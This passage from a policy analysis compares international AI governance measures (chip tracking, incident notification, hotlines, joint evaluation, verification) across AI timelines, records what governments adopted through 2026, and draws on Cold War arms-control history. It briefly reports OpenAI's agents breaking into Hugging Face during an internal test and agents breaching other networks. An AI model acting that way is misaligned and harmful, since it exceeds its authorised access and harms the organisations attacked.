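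Critics also have two objections that don't depend on China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location functions could create new weaknesses in the chips, including those that American allies use. The other objection is to surveillance, because a government that knows who owns every large cluster and what they train on it could cut off a university or company that displeased it. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to the use of thousands of chips for months, which leaves ordinary users alone. But as the table above shows, a limit that protects small users today may exempt a dangerous training run two years from now. Lowering the limit exposes many more people to monitoring, and better technology for locating chips won't remove that trade-off.

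On balance, the critics are right about the system the United States is now building. It is probably low-regret for Washington, but it is a weapon in a trade dispute as well as a safety measure. Registering chips at the factory avoids most of this criticism, since a serial number in a database doesn't reveal where a chip is or who is using it. Registration is also the hardest step to make up for later if it is skipped.

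### What reciprocal tracking would change

The balance looks better if both countries count chips and share the results. Each could register every large cluster on its territory, whoever made the chips, and tell the other government their total computing power. Inspectors from both countries could then count chips at a few sites chosen at random. This would include China's own chips, which American export law doesn't cover, and each government would learn about as much as it revealed.

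The imprecision of timing checks would become an advantage. An error of 20 miles makes smugglers harder to find, but a check can still confirm which country a chip is in without revealing the exact building. China would not accept servers run by Nvidia, and a server has to be fairly close to the chip to be useful, so each government would need a few servers it trusts inside the other's territory.

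Reciprocal reporting leaves some hard problems. An honest Chinese total would include smuggled chips, and reporting them might help American prosecutors find the suppliers. The two governments could avoid this by reporting computing power without serial numbers, or by agreeing not to use the totals as evidence in smuggling cases. The totals would also show each government how far ahead or behind it was. That might calm a country that had overestimated its rival, or convince a country that had underestimated its rival to race harder, and it is hard to predict which.

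Export controls are the hardest of these problems. Beijing would probably want them relaxed in return for its cooperation, and the American negotiators kept them out of their September proposal. Relaxing them would also make a later halt harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that controls keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in verification. An American who thinks alignment is easy and one who thinks it is hard could therefore both oppose the concession, for opposite reasons.

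A modest exchange of chip totals for large clusters would still be low-regret for both the United States and China, provided that neither used it to enforce its trade rules. It would reveal little that intelligence agencies couldn't estimate from satellite pictures and electricity use, and it would give inspectors a starting point if a halt ever became necessary. The Chip Security Act, the bill now before Congress, covers exports. Under it, Washington would learn about chips in Malaysia but would not get a count of the chips in Virginia and Texas, which Beijing would want in return.

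## Checking the measures against short timelines and fast takeoff

An exchange of chip totals between the United States and China would come too late if it began after someone had trained a system that nobody could control. It would also help little if inspectors needed a month to investigate a suspicious cluster while AI systems were improving every week. Neither failure depends on how hard alignment is, so a measure can look good at all ten of Martin's difficulty levels and still fail.

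Governments therefore have to ask two more questions about each measure: whether it will be ready before it is needed, which depends on timelines, and whether it will then work faster than events unfold, which depends on takeoff speed. Transformative AI could arrive next year and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2045 and advance rapidly within weeks, although Martin, Bullock and Katzke expect long timelines and slow takeoff to go together.

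### How long each measure takes

| Measure | Time to build | Basis | Time to act | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Months, or longer if countries first need new laws | Judgement | 24 hours under Ortega's proposal; up to 15 days under SB 53 | Sourced |
| Crisis hotline | About two months from signing to opening, for the 1963 link | Sourced, but a single case | Minutes to acknowledge a message, hours to answer it | Judgement |
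| Shared evaluation science | Months for a joint test; unknown for a test that catches a model hiding its intentions | Judgement | Weeks to months for a thorough study | Judgement, from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic |
| Verification research | None for basic inspections; 1–3 years for processors added to chips; 2–5 years for new chips | Scher and Thiergart | Seconds for a power monitor; days for an inspection | Kimpson for the monitor; judgement for the inspection |
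| Compute tracking | None for counting chips at declared sites; years for a full register | Scher and Thiergart for the count; judgement for the register | Days or weeks to follow up a missing chip | Judgement |

Of these measures, verification varies most in how long it takes to build. Scher and Thiergart think that most of their methods need years of research, but that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for missing technology. A government in a hurry could therefore send more inspectors instead of waiting for better chips. The inspected country would have to expose more of its secrets, so an agreement would be harder to reach.

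AI might shorten some of these times. Agents that write code can help design a tamper-proof processor or look for flaws in a network tap, but they can do much less to speed up chip manufacturing or legislation.

### What it costs to be late

Suppose there is a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives within one year and a 30% chance that it arrives within four. A measure that takes one year to build then has a 95% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes four years has a 70% chance. To have the same expected value, the slower measure must be about 1.36 times (0.95 ÷ 0.70) as valuable as the faster one if ready in time.

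The calculation ignores any use a measure has after transformative AI arrives, though a hotline or a chip register could still be useful then. It also leaves out the quicker measure's three extra years of service. Both omissions matter, but they bias the result in opposite directions.

A ratio like this is useful mainly when two measures compete for the same engineers or the same minister's attention. Otherwise a government can start both at once. Starting the slower one immediately matters more, because a year's delay can't be made up later.

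### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The 5% and 30% are invented, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that they may be too low. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for running finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reported this contrast. Doubling in seven months is fast, but completing about half of the short tasks doesn't double the pace of research, since people still have to do the rest and decide which tasks are worth doing.

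METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

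The doubling may instead reflect a one-time boost from reasoning models. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support, since it found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. On this reading, progress is faster than it used to be, but not because AI is speeding up its own development.

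OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss look more alarming. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which later stages of training greatly improved OpenAI's models. The slow early trend therefore understates how fast AI was already improving. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so fixing the problem would have released the gains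 from two years of ordinary human research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but it is a plausible alternative to AI-driven research as an explanation. The next few models should help show which is right, because clearing a backlog would speed up progress only once.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI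 betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October account is older but deserves more weight because it includes measurements, while the November one is a remark in an interview.

### Forecasts that are decades apart

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

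The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", expects something similar far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

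Neither group has a fully reliable record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less. The panel also answered before OpenAI and METR published their autumn findings.

The AI Futures forecasts swing a great deal. When "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, the forecasters' medians for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay in Asterisk that November, they had moved two to four years later. The forecasts then began to move closer again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest single reason for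 November's change. The group now infers a speed-up from that study to which even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance. The group is therefore either learning quickly or relying heavily on one partly redacted report.

The worked example in the table below shows how much this disagreement matters. For the distant forecast, it takes 2050 to mean a 50% chance of arrival by then and assumes the same risk every year. For the near forecast, it uses the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for the first year and an invented 90% for the fourth.

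| Forecast | Arrived after one year | Arrived after four years | How much more a four-year measure must be worth than a one-year measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 3% | 11% | 1.09 times |
| Worked example | 5% | 30% | 1.36 times |
| Near | 50% | 90% | 5 times |

A government that accepts the distant forecast can choose measures almost entirely by how well they would work. Under the near forecast, speed matters more than almost anything else, and new secure chips are a poor choice because they take two to five years. Inspections, a hotline and a first joint test can all be set up quickly, so governments can start on them without deciding which forecast is right.

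### Keeping up with a fast takeoff

Davidson (2026) warns in *Updates from METR report* against treating short timelines and a fast takeoff as the same conclusion. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

For AI progress to speed itself up, better models have to do more research work, that work has to raise the total research effort, and that effort has to produce still better models. The second step is the doubtful one, because research also needs chips for experiments, and a shortage could leave a huge automated workforce waiting for results. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about such shortages, but a shortage could still slow research later.

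Narayanan and Kapoor expect a different obstacle. They argued in Asterisk that building strong AGI requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. They have also conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI research starts to improve itself, so the next year or two of research automation may test their view.

Delays that are tolerable today would become serious in a fast takeoff. Anthropic's August risk report assessed the company's models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old pace of progress, 113 days brings as much progress as about seven months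 did before. At ten times the old pace, it would bring about three years' worth, and the finding would describe models no longer in use.

Evaluators could work faster than METR did, since METR was also studying the whole company. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

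Every entry in the next table is a judgement about what would remain useful.

| Measure | Short timelines | Long timelines | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A few triggers and a duty officer | Full rules and a long record of cases | Lessons that prevent the next accident | The first warning, but not the later report |
| Crisis hotline | Almost all of it, if it opens soon | All of it, if staff keep practising | Calming disputes over cyberattacks | Agreeing on an emergency halt |
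| Shared evaluation science | Common scoring and report formats | Better tests for hidden behaviour | Regular retesting of new models | Automated tests that raise an alarm |
| Verification research | Inspectors, whistleblowers and pilot equipment | Secure chips and jointly trusted data centres | Checks that improve alongside AI | Whatever is already installed |
| Compute tracking | A count of the largest known clusters | A register that starts at the factory | Thresholds that regulators revise each year | A list of sites to shut down |

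Short timelines hurt verification research most, because its best products take the longest to build. Fast takeoff hurts shared evaluation most, because a careful test takes weeks and its result may soon be out of date. The hotline holds up best under both because it is quick to set up and use, although a leader who answers it still needs evidence from the other measures to know what to ask for.

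### Why a fast takeoff makes a halt harder to arrange

Martin and colleagues call the effect of takeoff speed on a moratorium "somewhat paradoxical". People want a halt largely because they fear that a fast takeoff would leave no time to correct mistakes, but a fast takeoff would also leave governments too little time to agree on a halt and set up enforcement.

They see two ways around this. Governments could act early in a slow takeoff, when the danger is clear but not imminent. Or a fast takeoff could make the danger so obvious that every major government acts at once. The second route seems much less reliable. Frightened governments might reach an agreement in days, but they would still need a count of the chips and inspectors who know where the chips are. The US and China had not announced the opening of even their modest incident channel eight weeks after agreeing to it.

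Martin and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance to a moratorium that starts when AI crosses a set line, such as being able to replace human scientists. Most of the negotiating would then happen at a calmer time. The line would have to be quick to measure, and pretraining loss is one candidate. Anthropic's Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

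A developer can measure loss before the later stages of training begin, so a limit on loss could take effect before anyone had a finished model. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but lists drawbacks to using it for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could stay below the limit and still build a much more capable system. Companies also prepare text for their models in different ways, which makes their loss scores hard to compare. Two rival governments would need to settle such details long before the limit mattered.

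Martin and colleagues note that AI might help monitor compliance, but a moratorium would probably also slow the development of tools for doing so. Governments that want AI-assisted inspection therefore have a reason to develop it with today's models.

### Whether long timelines are a reason to wait

If the median expert is right about 2050, a government might reasonably ask why it should act now. By then, most of today's AI chips will be scrap, today's tests will be trivial, and officials may have forgotten the purpose of the hotline they set up. Martin and colleagues partly agree. They think preparing for a moratorium now could be counterproductive if the time to spend political capital on it is still far off.

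The argument applies much less to incident notification and hotlines, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' networks and rival governments could already misread such an attack. These measures would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, and regular use keeps the channels working.

Long timelines weaken the case for expensive equipment more than the case for research. Fitting every large data centre with the first generation of monitoring hardware would be wasteful if operators were going to replace the chips several times before anyone negotiated a limit. Engineers would learn most of the same lessons from a few pilot sites at a small fraction of the price. Registering new chips is cheap enough to begin anyway, and regulators could use each generation to practise for the next.

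Even the distant forecast in the table, with a median of 2050, gives an 11% chance that transformative AI will arrive within four years. Governments that wait because 2050 seems the most credible estimate would be accepting that chance of having nothing ready in order to save the cost of some diplomats, a few pilot projects and a database.

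## What governments adopted between 2023 and 2026

Governments have had three years since the first AI safety summit to start on the five measures. A scale with four steps shows how far they have got:

- Announced: governments have publicly promised the measure.
- Specified: they have written down who must do what, when, and in response to which events.
- Operating: staff are doing it regularly.
- Used: somebody has relied on it in a real decision or emergency.

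Only cooperation between governments counts here, so the reporting duties that the EU and California impose on companies score zero. The Paris Call in the table is a declaration that France and several other countries signed in November 2026.

| Measure | Best score among any governments | United States and China | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Announced | Announced | Paris Call signers promised to share information on serious incidents but set no triggers or deadlines. The OECD has a common form that nobody has to send. |
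| Crisis hotline | Announced | Announced | Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September but have not announced its opening. |
| Shared evaluation science | Operating | Announced | NAAIMES members have run three joint exercises and published a guide. Bessent expects the US and China to compare testing methods. |
| Verification research | Announced, barely | Nothing | Most versions of the Paris Call mention verification. Private donors and companies are behind much of the prototype work. |
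| Compute tracking | Nothing | Nothing | A bill in Congress would track exported American chips, but there is no public agreement to exchange totals. |

None of the measures has reached the fourth step. Shared evaluation comes closest, but there is no public record of a government approving, delaying or blocking a model because of a joint result. The scores are judgements, and a more generous scorer might rate incident notification as half specified because of the OECD form.

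### Four summits

| Summit | What participants promised | What followed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agreed to study the risks of frontier AI together | A regular international report on AI safety, and the first government safety institutes | Russia (the US and China both signed) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would not accept, and ministers promised to work on common ones | About a dozen companies published safety frameworks, but governments agreed on no common levels | The Chinese government, though the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledge |
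| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries endorsed inclusive and sustainable AI | Money for public-interest AI projects | The US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed wider access to AI | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and knowledge | None of the leading AI powers |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which required almost nothing specific. At New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI outright, but his government still endorsed the declaration. A vague text doesn't guarantee signatures, though, since the US and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement even though it contained hardly any obligations.

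The Seoul summit produced the most concrete promises, including the one that most clearly failed. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals for common thresholds of severe risk in time for the Paris summit, which adopted none. A threshold that obliges a government to stop a developer is close to a binding limit, so this failure is consistent with the idea that governments agree more easily on low-regret measures than on limits.

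### How the safety institutes became a measurement network

The Seoul summit also led to the most successful of these efforts. Ten countries and the EU agreed there to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network of institutes, which China never joined, first met in San Francisco that November.

The word "safety" then gradually disappeared from the names of these bodies. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network took its present name, NAAIMES, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead.

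The network may have changed its name to keep the United States involved. The country did not take part in the agent exercise in July 2025, but CAISI hosted the network's meeting in the month of the renaming. This timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. A drawback of the narrower remit is that members who only measure models don't have to agree on what a government should do about a bad result. That may be one reason shared evaluation is operating but not yet used.

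### The G7 and OECD forms

In February 2025, the OECD released two forms that companies can fill in. One has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The other is for reporting how a company identifies risks, tests its models and protects them from theft. This second form is part of the G7's Hiroshima process, which published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023.

About twenty organisations answered the G7 questionnaire in its first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft but no Chinese developer. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The answers are useful for learning what companies say they do, but a company can complete the questionnaire without reporting accidents to anyone.

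The OECD's incident form contributed to a common standard for reporting AI incidents, but most countries still had no law requiring such reports. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) arranges AI rules in layers, with laws at the top, followed by standards, assessment procedures, tools and certification. It uses incident reporting as a test case because the area was so undeveloped. Most jurisdictions also lacked standard incident categories and systematic procedures, whereas regulators and researchers had given AI fairness years of attention.

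### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set the terms for two new AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring all countries together to discuss it. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva a few days later.

The United States had opposed the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN can evidently produce reports and hold meetings without US support, but it needs that support to test unreleased American models or learn about accidents inside American companies.

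China has been building another forum. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair of a conference held at the same time called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The chair in effect endorsed incident notification and hotlines, but the call did not establish either.

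### Promises after the July break-in

Governments made promises soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. Four days later, the United States and China announced their incident channel. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not joined the September call at its launch, but the declaration France hosted in November cited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the work it built on.

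On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the companies accepted four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering turning them into binding rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

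Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, put the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair description in September, but the accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

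No foreign government is a party to the accord, so it adds nothing to the international scores. It could still help indirectly, because auditors inside American companies would be well placed to notice incidents. Microsoft, which signed the Paris Call, is not one of the six companies.

### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting on 9 November. The signers made three commitments, set out in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

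- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository of testing material.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose known risks and install ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- They will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

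The point about internal use is an advance, since the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. The whistleblower promise would also help with verification. The wording on incidents is very cautious, though. The signers see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text doesn't mention chips.

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, and notes that others could still join. The Dutch government's copy, posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three extra countries probably joined late, but Sakana AI's omission is harder to explain.

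The copies also differ on the word "verification". The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas where signers want urgent results, but the Canadian text doesn't. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, but verification research has so little official support that its score in the table depends heavily on that word.

Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported this in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, along with a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared risk limits, so the limits that ministers promised at Seoul were still missing two and a half years later. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised under the declaration to share information with foreign governments,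 although their own government hasn't joined it.

Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would at least bring the norms to the two most important absentees, the United States and China, which both belong to the G20.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados and also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The suggested starting point was safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management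 framework within a year*, 2026).

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called for holding AI companies to account, as governments do with companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

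A year might be enough, since the scientific panel went from a resolution to a preliminary report in less time. But governments could create the panel over American objections, while independent oversight of American companies would need American consent. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December, so his successor will take over with about eleven months left before the deadline.

The Barbados summit also showed that many countries want AI diplomacy to bring them investment and basic computing power. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries, and the summit's final document urged more investment in the Global South. Countries short of chips have little reason to care about a register of chips held elsewhere, but offering them access to a shared pool in return for joining the register might change that.

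### How ready individual countries are

Promises made at summits depend on what each government can do at home. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China and Ethiopia. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, produced it. Most of the writers came from Chinese universities and institutes, with a co-lead at Cambridge and contributors from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud.

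The assessors checked 130 yes-or-no facts in laws, official announcements and other public records, and used them to give each country a tier (S, A, B, C or D) on 22 indicators. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
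| Taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation methods | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance checks | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review | About 40% |
| Red teaming and testing of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |

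About six of the 24 countries do reasonably well on incident reporting, and at most seven do on cross-border notification. Given the criteria, even these figures probably overstate how well the countries are doing.

To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a public record of officials receiving or handling a real incident since 2024. Tier S also requires formal arrangements for passing the information on, and either reporting that covers near misses or evidence that officials have responded to incidents listed in public databases. A country can therefore reach tier S without covering near misses, so the published share doesn't show how many countries cover them.

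The criteria for cross-border notification are similarly lenient. A country reaches tier A if it has taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and has either signed an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI or issued a joint warning or guidance with a foreign agency. Two allies could qualify with one cyber drill and one joint guidance document, without showing that either would tell a rival about an escaped agent.

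Other choices lower the results. The assessors don't count general cybersecurity laws that don't mention AI, even if those laws would require an attack by an AI agent to be reported. They searched only public sources and acknowledge that finding no evidence doesn't mean a country has no arrangements. They also left out military AI, and their cut-off date of 31 August came before the autumn's announcements.

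The sample isn't representative either. The assessors chose countries partly for the availability of public information, and 13 of the 24 are high-income, the group with the best results. They also credited France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations, so one EU law can raise all three countries' scores. The share for the whole world is probably lower, and the assessors warn against extending their findings to other countries.

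The method's most useful feature is that it assesses action as well as rules, so a country with a reporting law but no recorded incident doesn't reach tier A. This resembles the difference between specified and operating measures, and the results show the same pattern in that fewer countries exchange information than take part in international bodies.

The assessment's recommendations are close to Western ones. They include sharing near misses, naming specialist contacts across borders, agreeing on escalation criteria and response deadlines, and exploring hardware-based verification. They build on the OECD's incident form, although China is not an OECD member. The assessment's list of mechanisms does not include counting chips. Experts in Beijing and Paris evidently agree on most of what a reporting system should contain, so a lack of ideas isn't holding governments back.

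### Cost, secrecy, rivalry and pressure

Cost explains very little of this pattern, because governments began joint testing without first opening the hotline, which is cheaper.

Secrecy better explains which measures governments adopted. The network's published exercises on language and agents used models that anyone could download or that it didn't name, so the results embarrassed nobody. Governments would reveal more by reporting incidents, which exposes failures, or chip totals, which shows how strong a country is. The country assessments support this explanation, since governments do much better at writing standards than at sharing bad news. But secrecy doesn't explain why there is still no working hotline for AI, since a hotline also reveals little.

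Rivalry mostly explains why no measure in the US-China column has got past the first step. It can't explain why friendly governments have no duty to warn one another, since the members of the testing network could have agreed on one in 2024 without China's agreement.

Among allies, whether a measure was adopted probably depended on whether governments already had the legal authority for it. Evaluators already had staff, budgets and models to test, so they could start working together without a new law. A government that promises to report incidents must first make its companies report to it, and most of the assessed countries don't have a well-established system for that. Compute tracking needs either legislation or chip makers' cooperation, and in Washington the legislation has become part of a trade dispute.

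Pressure after an accident seems to produce promises. The first three years of summits created no AI incident channel between rivals. The four months after the Hugging Face attack brought the US-China agreement, the White House Accord, the Paris Call and Guterres's deadline. This is only one before-and-after comparison, and other factors may also have contributed, since AI was becoming much more capable in those months and heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Still, several of the autumn promises concern exactly what went wrong in July, such as shutting down models during internal use.

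Low-regret measures have not always been easy to adopt, because a lack of objections doesn't give anyone a motive to do the work. Verification research is the clearest example. It is cheap, so governments have few reasons to refuse it, but they also have little reason to hurry, because no treaty needs the equipment yet and an accident makes people want a crisis hotline rather than meters to monitor power use.

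The evidence still supports the weaker claim that these measures are easier to adopt than binding limits. Governments have one of the five operating and have at least announced three more, but they have not managed to agree even on what level of risk would be too high.

The June 1963 hotline memorandum came with an annex that specified the cable route, the teleprinters and the coding equipment, and the link opened 71 days later. By 5 December 2026, 71 days after the White House announced the AI incident channel, neither government had publicly said who would answer it.

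## Whether small technical agreements led to larger ones in other fields

People who favour a foundations-first strategy want governments to adopt low-regret measures before they negotiate binding limits. Many hope that these measures will make the limits easier to agree on, while critics fear that governments will do the easy part and stop, and there are examples of both outcomes in other fields.

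| Field | Modest measure | Larger goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies in Europe | Advance notice of military exercises, 1975 and 1986 | Cuts in tanks, artillery and aircraft | Treaty in 1990; Russia left it in 2023 |
| Nuclear tests | Joint seismic research, from 1976 | A ban on all tests | Treaty in 1996, still not in force |
| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention on research and monitoring, 1985 | Limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone | Montreal Protocol in 1987, still in force |
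| Biological weapons | Yearly exchange of information, from 1987 | Inspections | Negotiations collapsed in 2001 |
| Climate | American "no regrets" policy, about 1989–1992 | Binding limits on emissions | The US never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol |

### Military exercises in Europe

During the Cold War, a large military exercise could hide preparations for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, 35 countries therefore made a legally non-binding promise to give 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops.

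Countries announced 72 large military exercises between 1975 and 1986, according to Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference. Observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions. At the time, the Los Angeles Times article *Europe Security Pact Approved* described compliance as "spotty to non-existent". Negotiating limits directly worked no better. Separate talks on cutting troops in Central Europe opened in 1973 and never produced a treaty.

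A conference to strengthen the Helsinki measures opened in Stockholm in January 1984. It was the only East-West arms control negotiation to survive the Soviet boycott of late 1983. NATO proposed concrete measures within a week, but according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, delegates spent most of the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt such measures or just declare peaceful intentions. The breakthrough came in August 1986, when Moscow accepted on-site inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* quoted a Western diplomat who thought this could have "heavy implications" for other talks.

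| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| What triggers it | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Limits on exercises | None | None above 75,000 troops without two years' notice |
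| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

The new rules worked much better than the old ones. Schärli, who had helped negotiate them, looked at 18 inspections and found a general will to follow the agreement in all of them. There were rumours, though, that some had not respected its spirit.

Talks on a treaty to cut conventional weapons began in March 1989, and 22 countries signed it in November 1990. It required them to remove more than 38,500 weapons. *The Treaty and the Mission*, a history of the treaty's inspections, calls the Stockholm agreement "the first step" in a series of agreements that all came to rely on inspectors.

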